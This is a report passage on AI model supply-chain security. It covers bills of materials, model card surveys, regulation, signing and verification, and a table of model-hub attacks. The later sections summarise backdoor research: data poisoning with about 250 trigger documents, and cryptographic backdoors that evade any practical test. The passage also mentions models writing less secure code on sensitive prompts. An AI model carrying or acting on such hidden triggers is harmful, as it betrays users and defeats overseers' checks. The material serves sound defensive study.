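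In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) criticise the G7 list because none of its "minimum elements" is mandatory. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. This makes the entries harder to search, because a program can't compare two paragraphs about security as reliably as it can compare two digests.

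Few organisations produce AI bills of materials so far. Vandendriessche and colleagues attribute this to limited awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping a bill up to date. Their system avoids some of that work by creating and signing the bill during training. Friedman and Leiserson still described the practice as nascent in June 2026, although several security companies were selling tools for it and more than one large contractor claimed to use these bills internally.

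### What 97,940 generated bills contain

Since few publishers issue bills of materials, researchers have made their own. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a free OWASP tool on each Hugging Face model with more than 100 downloads. The tool writes a CycloneDX bill from what it can collect from the model card and the rest of the repository. The results therefore show how much of a bill a program can fill in from public information, not the quality of bills that publishers wrote themselves.

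The tool also scores each bill out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and calculates:

Score = P × Σ (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × weight

The weight is the number of points available for a category, and P is a penalty for missing important fields. The mean score for the 97,940 bills was 54.31. The category averages show where the points came from:

| Category | Average completeness | Weight | Average points |
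|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% | 20 | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 40.00% | 20 | 8.00 |
| Basic identity and licence | 81.75% | 20 | 16.35 |
| Model card | 19.51% | 30 | 5.85 |
| External links | 68.02% | 10 | 6.80 |
| Total before the penalty | | | 57.00 |

Dividing 54.31 by 57.00 gives about 0.953, an average penalty of just under 5%. The tool deducts 5% from a bill that lacks five or more important fields, so most of the bills probably lost exactly 5%. A bill with the lowest recorded value in every category would have 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the 5% deduction, which was the lowest score in the study.

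The tool itself fills in the required fields, such as the bill's serial number and the name of its format, so every bill starts with 20 points. The mean score of 54 is therefore not the percentage of information that publishers supplied. The highest score was only 68.7.

A licence appeared in 73.1% of the bills, and at least one dataset appeared in 39.4%. Only 16.7% listed technical limitations, and 9.8% included an assessment of safety risks. Almost every bill had a description, but Erfan and colleagues found more than placeholder text in only 211 of them.

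The tool must have caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 bills contained an intended use, an ethical consideration or a test metric, yet many model cards do. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards. They also found information about a model's use under 97 different headings, which helps explain how a program could miss it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's rules may affect which fields appear. The 19.5% for model cards probably underestimates what publishers have written, but anyone who relies on this tool may get similarly incomplete bills.

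Teams that have written a research paper already have much of the material for a model card, and models with a paper tended to have more complete bills of materials. Among models that linked to a paper and named a dataset, 49.0% listed technical limitations, compared with 7.2% of those that did neither.

The 269 bills with the top score included many for GGUF versions of well-known models. A repackager can copy the original developer's model card, so a high score doesn't show that anyone documented or tested the repackaged file. The scored fields also don't include the parent model and the digests of the weight files, which the hospital's security team needed most. The study therefore can't show how many of these models a team could trace after a compromise.

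### The 500 most-downloaded models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 425 (85.0%) stated a licence and 376 (75.2%) had what the researchers call safety-specific fields.

Only 106 of the sampled models (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, a list of uses that the developer forbids. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models, but the researchers did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would have raised the share to about 40%, since Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. A policy is also hard to enforce if downloaders never see it.

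The safety figures appear to rest on a keyword search across twelve categories of risk, which can't show whether the developer tested anything. A card that only warns "This model may produce harmful content" could count, and so could one with a page of results from attempts to obtain harmful content.

Several of the keywords aren't specific to safety. The category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", and the information security category includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that mentions "coding capabilities" would count in both. These were the two most common categories, with 256 and 288 models, and the researchers don't report how many cards matched only on such general words. The 75.2% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these cards that discuss safety.

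Chae and colleagues also found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords on a model's card. The developer was a better predictor, with more keywords on cards from Meta and Google and fewer on Qwen's. Heavy use therefore does not seem to lead developers to write more about safety, at least among models that are already very popular.

### A proposed safety card

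To replace vague warnings, Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card. Its main parts cover:

- **Heritage:** the base model, any merging, and any other model that influenced this one through its answers or feedback
- **Alignment:** how the developer trained the model to behave safely, and whether the feedback came from people or from another AI model
- **Observed behaviour:** what the model did when testers asked for something harmful directly, in other words, through role-play or over several turns
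- **Gaps:** known failures and whatever the developer did not test

The heritage part of a bill of materials requires more than a list of ancestor models usually contains. For example, a distilled model has none of its teacher's weights but may have picked up the teacher's tendencies to refuse or comply with requests. A security team that learned of a fault in the teacher would want to know about the distilled model.

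In the behaviour part of the template, the developer might write that the model refuses 95% of direct harmful requests, and give the number of test questions and the method of judging the answers. Another tester could then repeat the test. The template states that the results apply only to the release the developer tested, so a hobbyist who quantizes the model would have to test it again instead of copying the old card.

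The template runs to several pages of tables and checkboxes, and hobbyists may not complete it. Chae and colleagues cite research showing that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to help consumers, but they argue that model cards have more technical readers. That may be true of a company's engineers but is less convincing for people who download a chatbot to run at home. The researchers have not tested whether developers would fill in the card accurately or whether the card would change anyone's choices.

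### Why the surveys disagree

Human readers found model cards much less complete than the keyword search had suggested. Kadasi and colleagues, whose tests of popular sentiment models appear in the previous section, also had four people read the card for each of the 500 models. The readers rated the information for each of 39 elements in Hugging Face's template as full, partial or absent, and the majority rating was final.

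The table compares the four surveys. Each percentage is the share of models or cards with at least some information.

| Survey | Sample | Method | Training data | Limitations or safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded sentiment models | Four human readers per card | About 32% | About 4% for bias, risks and limitations |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Automatic extraction | 39.4% | 16.7% for limitations, 9.8% for safety risks |
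| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards for varied models | Graded as detailed, mentioned or absent | Not compared here | About 65% for safety evaluation |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models of any kind | Keyword search | Not measured | 75.2% for safety-specific fields |

The percentages vary partly because the studies sampled different models. The publishers of the sentiment models may have seen little reason to discuss risks. The most-downloaded models on the hub include chatbots from large companies with staff who write about safety. Mamirov and colleagues chose their 100 cards for variety, so their percentages may not hold for the hub as a whole.

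The surveys also counted different things. The keyword search needed only one matching word, while Kadasi and colleagues' readers looked for the content the template asks for. If a card named its training data in the general description instead of the proper section, they marked it as partial. Mamirov and colleagues distinguished mentions from detailed accounts and found that cards often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely covered them in depth.

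The surveys also seem to disagree about popularity, but they compared different groups of models. Kadasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between how complete a model's card was and its download rank, while Chae and colleagues found almost none. The 100 most popular sentiment models had more than 99.99% of all downloads in their group, so the other 400 in Kadasi and colleagues' sample had hardly any users. Their survey in effect compared popular models with neglected ones, while Chae and colleagues compared popular models with one another. Wu and colleagues also compared popular models with neglected ones, and found that the popular ones had longer cards. Both results can be right if documentation improves as a model goes from obscure to well known, and after that depends mostly on who made it.

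### Whether documentation is improving

Kadasi and colleagues selected their models in August 2024 and found some information on bias, risks and limitations in about 4% of cards. In 2026 the OWASP tool found technical limitations for 16.7% of models. The difference doesn't show that publishers have improved, because the later survey covered many other kinds of model and used a program instead of readers.

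Counts of cards have the same problem. The 2025 count in the PTMPicker paper left out empty cards, while the 2026 count by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues included them, so the two counts can't show a trend.

The hub's rapid growth makes averages harder to interpret. Erfan and colleagues counted 100,576 models created in 2022 and 1,145,805 created in 2025. If 30% of a million older models list their limitations and 20% of two million newer ones do, the average falls to 23%. This can happen even when no publisher has removed any documentation and many have improved their cards.

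A fair test would apply the same rules to the same models at different dates. Researchers could use each repository's Git history to grade its model card as it was in 2024 and as it is now. They could also compare new models from each year to see whether recent publishers start with better cards.

Human grading on that scale would be expensive, but language models could do much of it. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to grade the public documentation for 50 models, deciding each item by majority vote, for less than $3 in total. They plan to use the system to track documentation across releases. Researchers would first need to compare its grades with human grades, since a program that misclassifies a warning as a test result would repeat the error every year.

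## What laws and government buyers require

Publishers leave large gaps in documentation when it is voluntary. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make some developers document their models, but none of these laws requires signed weight files. Government advice on signatures is mostly optional.

### The EU's four duties

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a model's provider to:

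- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, including when rights holders opt out of having their work used
- publish a summary of the content used in training

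The Act gives developers of models released before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's text of 27 July 2026 labels the passages that changed, and none of them are in Article 53.

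Only the training summary has to be public. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and the websites that supplied the most material, normally the top 10% of those they collected from. A reader might learn that a model was trained on material from a particular news site. Developers don't have to include digests of the data, so nobody could use the summary to check a training record.

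### What open-source developers can skip

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public training summary.

Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a developer does not qualify for the exemption if its licence permits only research or non-commercial use, or requires very large users to get separate permission.

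Developers also lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. A common estimate of the computing used in training is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. If the laboratory in the earlier example trained its model of 27 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens, C would be about 3.2 × 10²⁴. That is about a third of the threshold, so the laboratory would probably keep its exemption.

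The exemption makes sense if open developers already publish what users need. The surveys of model cards in the previous section give reason to doubt that they do. The Act's introductory text encourages open-source developers to use model cards, but that text has no legal force.

### When someone modifies a model

Before the duties applied, the law firm Taylor Wessing thought that anyone who fine-tuned a general-purpose model into a new one would probably become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a company becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, only if modifying the model takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, such as the new training data.

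If the company that fine-tuned the laboratory's model trained it twice on 40,000 contracts averaging 5,000 tokens each, it would have used about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations by the same formula. The threshold is about 17,000 times that amount. The hobbyist who quantized the company's model did no training. Neither would have to document anything under Article 53, although repackaged files sometimes have more downloads than the originals.

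By its own figures, Cursor trained Composer 2 with about three times the computing that went into the Chinese base model, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would therefore probably count as a provider if it offered Composer 2 in the EU. It could not use the open-source exemption because it doesn't publish the weights.

### The Model Documentation Form

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a Model Documentation Form. Signing the code is voluntary, and providers can show the Commission in other ways that they comply with Article 53. The form separates the information authorities may request from the information companies building on the model should receive. The table gives the main categories.

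| Information | Authorities | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, release date, architecture and intended uses | On request | Yes | Optional |
| Type and sources of training data | On request | Yes | Only the separate training summary |
| Training method and reasons for design choices | On request | No | Optional |
| Computing and energy used in training | On request | No | Optional |

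Providers who sign the code agree only to consider publishing parts of the form. A company like Cursor would have to name its base model on the form, but its customers might still not learn which model it uses.

One field on the form is for evidence that the model is authentic, such as a secure hash. Providers need to supply this evidence only if it is available, so they can complete the form without computing a hash. Exempt open-source developers don't need to fill in the form, even though their users are the ones who download the files and could compare hashes.

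### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about 31 times the computing used for the laboratory's model in the example, so most models on a hub are far too small to be covered. Before releasing a model this large, the developer must publish a report, which can be in a model card, that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

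New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Neither law requires signed files or a public record of how the developer made the weights. SB 53 comes closest, but it only requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes. Similarly, the security measures for systemic-risk models in the EU's code of practice apply only until the developer makes the weights public, which is when outsiders can first check the file.

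Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. SB 53 will probably have little influence on signing unless legislators extend it to released weights.

### Official advice on signatures and data

Cybersecurity agencies have given more specific advice. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from four allied countries recommended signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of every artifact. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the NSA and several of the same partners advised organisations to record where their training data came from, compute hashes of it, and have whoever revises a dataset sign the new version. Developers who followed this advice would already have much of what they need for a training record.

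None of this advice is binding, and neither is the G7 list of elements for AI bills of materials. A government buyer can make these practices compulsory by writing them into a contract. In January 2026, the White House budget office stopped requiring US agencies to collect a standard security attestation from software suppliers, but an agency can still ask for one, or for a bill of materials.

### The House chairmen's report

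On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. The chairmen consider AI models harder to trace, because a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any mention of its origin.

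Airbnb told investigators that it uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so their spending records would not show how much they relied on these models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

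The report makes 12 recommendations, including an American programme to develop open models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI bill of materials (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The chairmen would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The federal ban would allow a few exceptions through a waiver process (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

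A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing in Congress in September (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Both are proposals, so companies don't have to follow them.

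### Country of origin or trusted build

The chairmen recommend two kinds of rule, a ban on Chinese-developed models and a requirement for trusted builds. Unlike the ban, the trusted-build requirement would depend on whether the buyer can confirm the publisher, the files and the stated inputs, whatever the country. The table shows how four releases would fare under each rule alone.

| Release | Ban on Chinese-developed models | Trusted build required |
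|---|---|---|
| A GGUF version of Qwen that independent testers have rebuilt exactly | Rejected | Accepted |
| A fake copy of an OpenAI model from an unknown account | Accepted if the buyer believes the label | Rejected |
| An American product with an undisclosed Chinese base model | Accepted until someone identifies the base | Rejected |
| An American model trained on poisoned data that the developer recorded correctly | Accepted | Accepted |

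#### The case for and against an origin rule

The best argument for an origin rule is that a trusted build doesn't protect buyers from the model's own developer. A valid signature from Alibaba shows that a model came from Alibaba, which doesn't help a buyer who distrusts the company. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) noted that Chinese law compels developers to give public security authorities "technical support and assistance" on request. The November report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

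Testing might not expose a deliberate backdoor. An article in War on the Rocks warns that a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks, and urges independent verification before anyone builds on a Chinese base model. The article cites Protect AI's count of suspicious models on Hugging Face, but this is weaker evidence about Chinese models than it appears, because the count covered uploads from any country.

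Dependence on Chinese models is a separate concern. The chairmen report that some new licences for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate their own agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company can keep running the weights it already has, but it might lose access to later versions.

An origin rule is hard to apply when models have mixed ancestry. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research showing that country labels can hide which models a product was built on. Composer 2 is one example. Distillation makes the rule even harder to apply. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of training on answers from American models. If an American company distilled one of the resulting models, lawmakers would have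 to decide whether its product was Chinese-developed, even though it contained no Chinese weights.

A ban would also have significant drawbacks. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading hub over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report. The best American open model ranked tenth in the independent ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models can offer lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

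The risk also depends on how a company uses a model. The committees accept that running Chinese models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. A blanket ban applies equally to a model on an isolated server and one that can act on customers' accounts.

#### The case for and against a trusted-build rule

A trusted-build rule addresses tampering by anyone. An origin rule would not stop a buyer from accepting some of the malicious uploads described earlier, because they imitated American companies. The records behind a trusted build would also help enforce an origin rule, since a buyer can't exclude models with Chinese ancestors without knowing what each model's ancestors are. The chairmen's proposals for a provenance standard and a bill of materials would supply some of that information, if developers report it honestly and someone checks.

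A federal agency that applied the rule strictly and required a complete trusted build would have very few models to choose from today, because publishers rarely record enough for outsiders to repeat a conversion, let alone the original training. The agency could instead start by requiring a signature from an identity it had confirmed separately, along with the digests of the parent model's files. These would let staff detect a substituted file and compare the named parent with the original developer's release, though staff would still have to decide whether to trust that developer.

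## Who signs and verifies models, and whether tampering falls

An agency that required signatures today could buy from a few large companies, but it would rule out most models on Hugging Face. Few publishers appear to sign their models, and the software that loads models rarely checks signatures. No published study has measured whether signing reduces tampering. The available evidence comes from past attacks and from ordinary software, where signing has a much longer history.

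### Which publishers sign

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA signs in the OMS format and puts a "Signed" badge on each model's page. It also signs models made by other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA released that copy of the model, not that Meta approved it.

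To check a model, users download its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run the model-signing program themselves. Users who follow the instructions get the certificate from the catalogue's own server, so an intruder there could replace the certificate, model and signature together.

IBM says it signs all the Granite 4.0 models it offers on Hugging Face. It is less clear how far Kaggle, Google's model hub, has adopted signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that engineers integrated signing into Kaggle, but then describes an experiment with a prototype that signed each model automatically during upload, under the uploader's Kaggle identity. OpenSSF does not say how many models were signed.

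Nobody appears to have published a count of Hugging Face repositories with an OMS signature. The closest figure is for signed commits in 2023, before OMS existed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.02 million commits from that year in about 100,000 repositories. Publishers had signed about 1,240 of the commits, or one in 1,600, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of the signatures as valid. The company declined to share its users' public keys, so the researchers could not find out what was wrong with the rest. A current count should be fairly easy to make by searching every repository's file list with a program for model.sig, the usual signature file.

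### Whether anyone checks

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used program for running models on groups of servers. When KServe starts a new copy of a model, it usually downloads the files from a hub or storage service and loads them without any check. Kliukovkin writes that enforcing signatures at this point "remains manual". Red Hat distributes a tool that can automate the check, but only for jobs an administrator has labelled.

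Kliukovkin proposes building the check into the part of KServe that downloads models, and timed downloads of files the size of models with about 7 billion and 70 billion weights to estimate how much time this would add.

| File size | Download alone | Hashing during download | Hashing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 seconds | 190.4 seconds | 203.6 seconds |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

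Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing the larger file afterwards added 53.4%, because the server had only 32 gigabytes of memory and had to read the whole file from disk again. These times don't include checking the signature, which took about 6 milliseconds in separate tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues. The time an automatic check takes is therefore a poor reason to leave it out.

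A strict check has to reject a model whose signature is missing, so anyone who can delete the signature can stop the service from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this risk to avoid running an altered model.

Companies may also adopt signature checks as a side effect of a higher priority, loading models faster. KServe can load a model packaged as a container image, the format companies commonly use for server programs. A server that has already stored the image can start another copy of a 140-gigabyte model in 11.7 seconds, compared with about 41 minutes to download it again. Tools for checking signatures on container images already exist, but they still need custom configuration to work with models.

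### Flagged models in public code

Programmers also use models that a scanner has warned about. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged. It found 3,757 of the models (22.1%), in 5,040 code repositories. Other publishers had made 419 new models by fine-tuning flagged ones.

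The researchers then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, leaving out test files. None of the patterns included a check of the model's digest, signature or origin. Some of the code tested a condition before loading a model, but only to choose between models or to see whether a copy was already on disk.

They also examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model and judged that 553 lacked protection against the reported problem. The 553 include code that did not explicitly turn on PyTorch's safe-loading option. Recent versions of PyTorch turn it on by default, so the figure overstates the danger for people who use them.

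The sample limits what the study can show about checking in general:

- **Flagged models only.** Careful programmers probably avoid models with a warning, so the sample is likely to contain too few of them. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether people check other models more often.
- **Warnings, not confirmed attacks.** Many flagged files are harmless.
- **Names in code.** A program that mentions a model may never load it. The model with the most mentions was one that Hugging Face made for automated testing.
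- **Common patterns.** The method kept the 50 most frequent patterns for each software library, so it could miss a check that only a few projects perform.
- **Public Python code.** A company might check models at a separate gate before its programmers can use them.

Most of these models probably had no signature to check either. Their users could still have pinned a commit or compared a digest.

### Signing in older kinds of software

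Developers have been able to sign software packages for decades. Schorlemmer and colleagues compared Hugging Face with Maven Central (Java packages), PyPI (Python packages) and Docker Hub (container images). The table gives their results for 2023.

| Site | What developers sign | Share signed | Valid signatures, as a share of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
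| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central is the only one of the four that requires signatures. Docker Hub's signing tool handles the keys and blocks uploads of faulty signatures, which explains why none of its signatures failed. On Maven Central and PyPI, almost all the failures involved keys that were expired, missing or otherwise faulty. The researchers found no increase in signing after well-known attacks such as SolarWinds, or after governments and industry groups recommended it. They also found that people who signed once tended to continue.

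Signing has since become much more common on sites that build it into automated publishing. Santos-Grueiro's *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) found signed build records for 51.4% of popular packages on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, and for 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Both samples included only packages with regular releases, so the shares for npm as a whole may be lower.

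Automatic signing can inflate signature counts, as it has for code commits. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits, but GitHub signs a commit with its own key when someone edits a file on its website. About half of the 62.6 million authors had only such platform signatures, and 0.74% had signed with a personal key. If hubs begin to sign every upload automatically, counts of signed models will be similarly ambiguous, because the signatures will depend on the hub's login system rather than on a key the publisher controls.

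*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) found that developers had correctly signed about 10% of commits in 60 popular code repositories, excluding commits from automated accounts and website edits. The share was 28.35% in security projects and 2.55% in machine learning projects, the lowest of the four fields studied.

#### Why developers do or don't sign

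Sharma and Kancherla suggest that many developers don't know about signing, find it hard to set up or struggle to manage keys on several computers. Sigstore removes the need to keep a key. For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), Kalu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners and found that this made signing easier. The remaining obstacles were connecting Sigstore to existing systems, privacy concerns and their organisations' policies. The researchers recruited partly through people who work on related security tools, so ordinary developers may find Sigstore harder to use.

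*Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examines about 3,900 problem reports for Sigstore and four similar tools. Many concerned command-line programs, rules about whom to trust, and signature checking. The tools have moved some of the work from the publisher, who signs a release once, to the users who verify it. Each user has to decide which identity to accept, and often has less reason than the publisher to do the work.

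### Trust rules applied to real releases

In November 2025 pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, introduced an optional rule that automatically rejects a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence of its origin. For example, if a project always publishes through an automated service that adds a signed build record, and a thief with a stolen password uploads a release by hand, the rule blocks that release because it lacks the record.

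But honest developers also upload by hand. Santos-Grueiro turned the rule on and tried to install 1,000 popular packages and 997 recently updated ones. The rule blocked 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the others (7.6%). One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures. It was a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published without a build record. Of 4,516 public projects that used the rule, 994 had made an exception for that release.

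Santos-Grueiro also applied the rule to 41 malicious releases from 12 past attacks that used stolen credentials. The rule flagged 17, and the other 24 belonged to packages with no earlier evidence to compare against. The attackers could have gotten 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence of their own, such as a build record from a repository they controlled.

Waiting one day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41, because the sites removed most of them within hours. This works only if someone else finds the problem first, and it also delays security fixes. Some fake models have stayed up longer, including the fake Qwen2 of March 2026.

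A rule like pnpm's would do little on Hugging Face today, since so few models have earlier signatures to compare with.

### Whether tampering falls

No published work appears to compare tampering before and after a hub adopted signing, or between similar groups of signed and unsigned models. NVIDIA's catalogue has a clear starting date, but the company has released no figures on tampering before or after it. Simple counts could also mislead, because users who start checking signatures may discover changes that previously went unnoticed. Reported tampering could then rise even if actual tampering fell.

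Some evidence suggests that signed records help after an attack. In December 2024, attackers released four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a package for image-recognition models. Two came through the project's own build system, and the attackers uploaded the other two with a token that the project had not revoked. Build attestations, which link a package to its source code and build logs, did not prevent the attack, but Steindler explains in *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems* that they helped people respond to it.

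The table below applies the safeguards to known attacks and demonstrations involving AI models. It is a judgement about what would probably have happened, based on these assumptions:

- The real developers had signed their models, and users knew which identity to expect.
- Publishers had recorded enough for others to rebuild converted files. In practice, none of the publishers in the census of 198 GGUF repositories had.
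- The user's software enforced the safeguard and did not merely show a warning.
- The attacker did not change methods in response.

"Stopped" means that the user would not have loaded the harmful file, even if it stayed on the hub.

| Incident | Would have stopped it | Would only have helped trace it | Would have done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 (demonstration) | Requiring EleutherAI's signature | Comparing the weights with GPT-J's | Safetensors |
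| Sabotage of training at ByteDance, reported in 2024 | None of these safeguards | A detailed training record | A signature on the finished model |
| Reuse of deleted account names, 2025 (demonstration) | Pinning a commit, or requiring the former owner's signature | The new owner's signature | The hub's login checks |
| Fake Qwen2 with a pickle file, March 2026 | Loading only safetensors, or requiring Alibaba's signature | The uploader's own signature | The hub's scanners |
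| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Requiring OpenAI's signature | The uploader's own signature | Safetensors and the copied model card |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026 | None of these safeguards | Owners' signatures, which would show whether any model had changed | Safetensors |
| Fake Qwen2 with mining software, autumn 2026 | Refusing custom code, or requiring Alibaba's signature | The uploader's own signature | Safetensors and the hub's scanners |
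| Fake Llama, November 2026 | Requiring Meta's signature, or refusing custom code, pickle files and unrestricted templates | The uploader's own signature | Safetensors for the weights alone |
| Mir2k's GGUF files, November 2026 | An independent rebuild, or rejecting files with extra data after the weights | Mir2k's own signature | Refusing custom code |
| timdedid's GGUF files, November 2026 | Comparing the chat template with the original developer's | timdedid's own signature | Refusing custom code, or a rebuild that used the same template |

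Requiring the expected publisher's signature would have stopped six of the ten cases, because those six relied on a false or abandoned name. But a user who insists on the original developer's signature has to give up every fine-tuned or quantized version by someone else, which many users would not accept.

Safer loading would have stopped three of the same six without any publisher having to sign. Users can adopt it on their own, so it is probably the better first step for most of them.

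The weakest assumption is that attackers would not adapt. If most users refused custom code, attackers would have more reason to hide instructions in chat templates, as Mir2k and timdedid did. The list also contains only attacks that somebody noticed or demonstrated, so it may leave out secretly altered weights, where a signature could be especially useful.

### Harm that a valid signature cannot exclude

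Attackers sometimes publish through the system that users trust. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages released through the projects' own approved publishing services. The pnpm rule flagged none of them. A trusted laboratory could similarly sign a model without knowing that someone had poisoned its training data.

#### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) tested how much poisoned text an attacker needs. The researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training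 text.

An attacker may therefore need to plant only a few hundred web pages, however much other text a laboratory collects. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for more complex behaviour or for the largest current models.

#### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can escape any practical test. In one design, the attacker adds a hidden routine that changes the model's behavior only when an input contains a valid digital signature. The attacker has the private key and can add a signature by making small changes to an input. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which is as hard as breaking the signature method.

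Someone who can inspect the weights might still find that routine, so the researchers made a second design for certain simple kinds of network. The attacker chooses the random numbers used in training to plant a backdoor, then trains the network normally on honest data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell the result from an honest network, even with full access to the weights and training data. If the training record included those random numbers, an exact rebuild would reproduce the backdoor. Having someone else choose the numbers would prevent this particular attack.

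The proof for the second design rules out a general test for confirming that any given model is free of backdoors, but it doesn't cover large language models. No known attack on a model hub has used either design.

#### Detection in 2026

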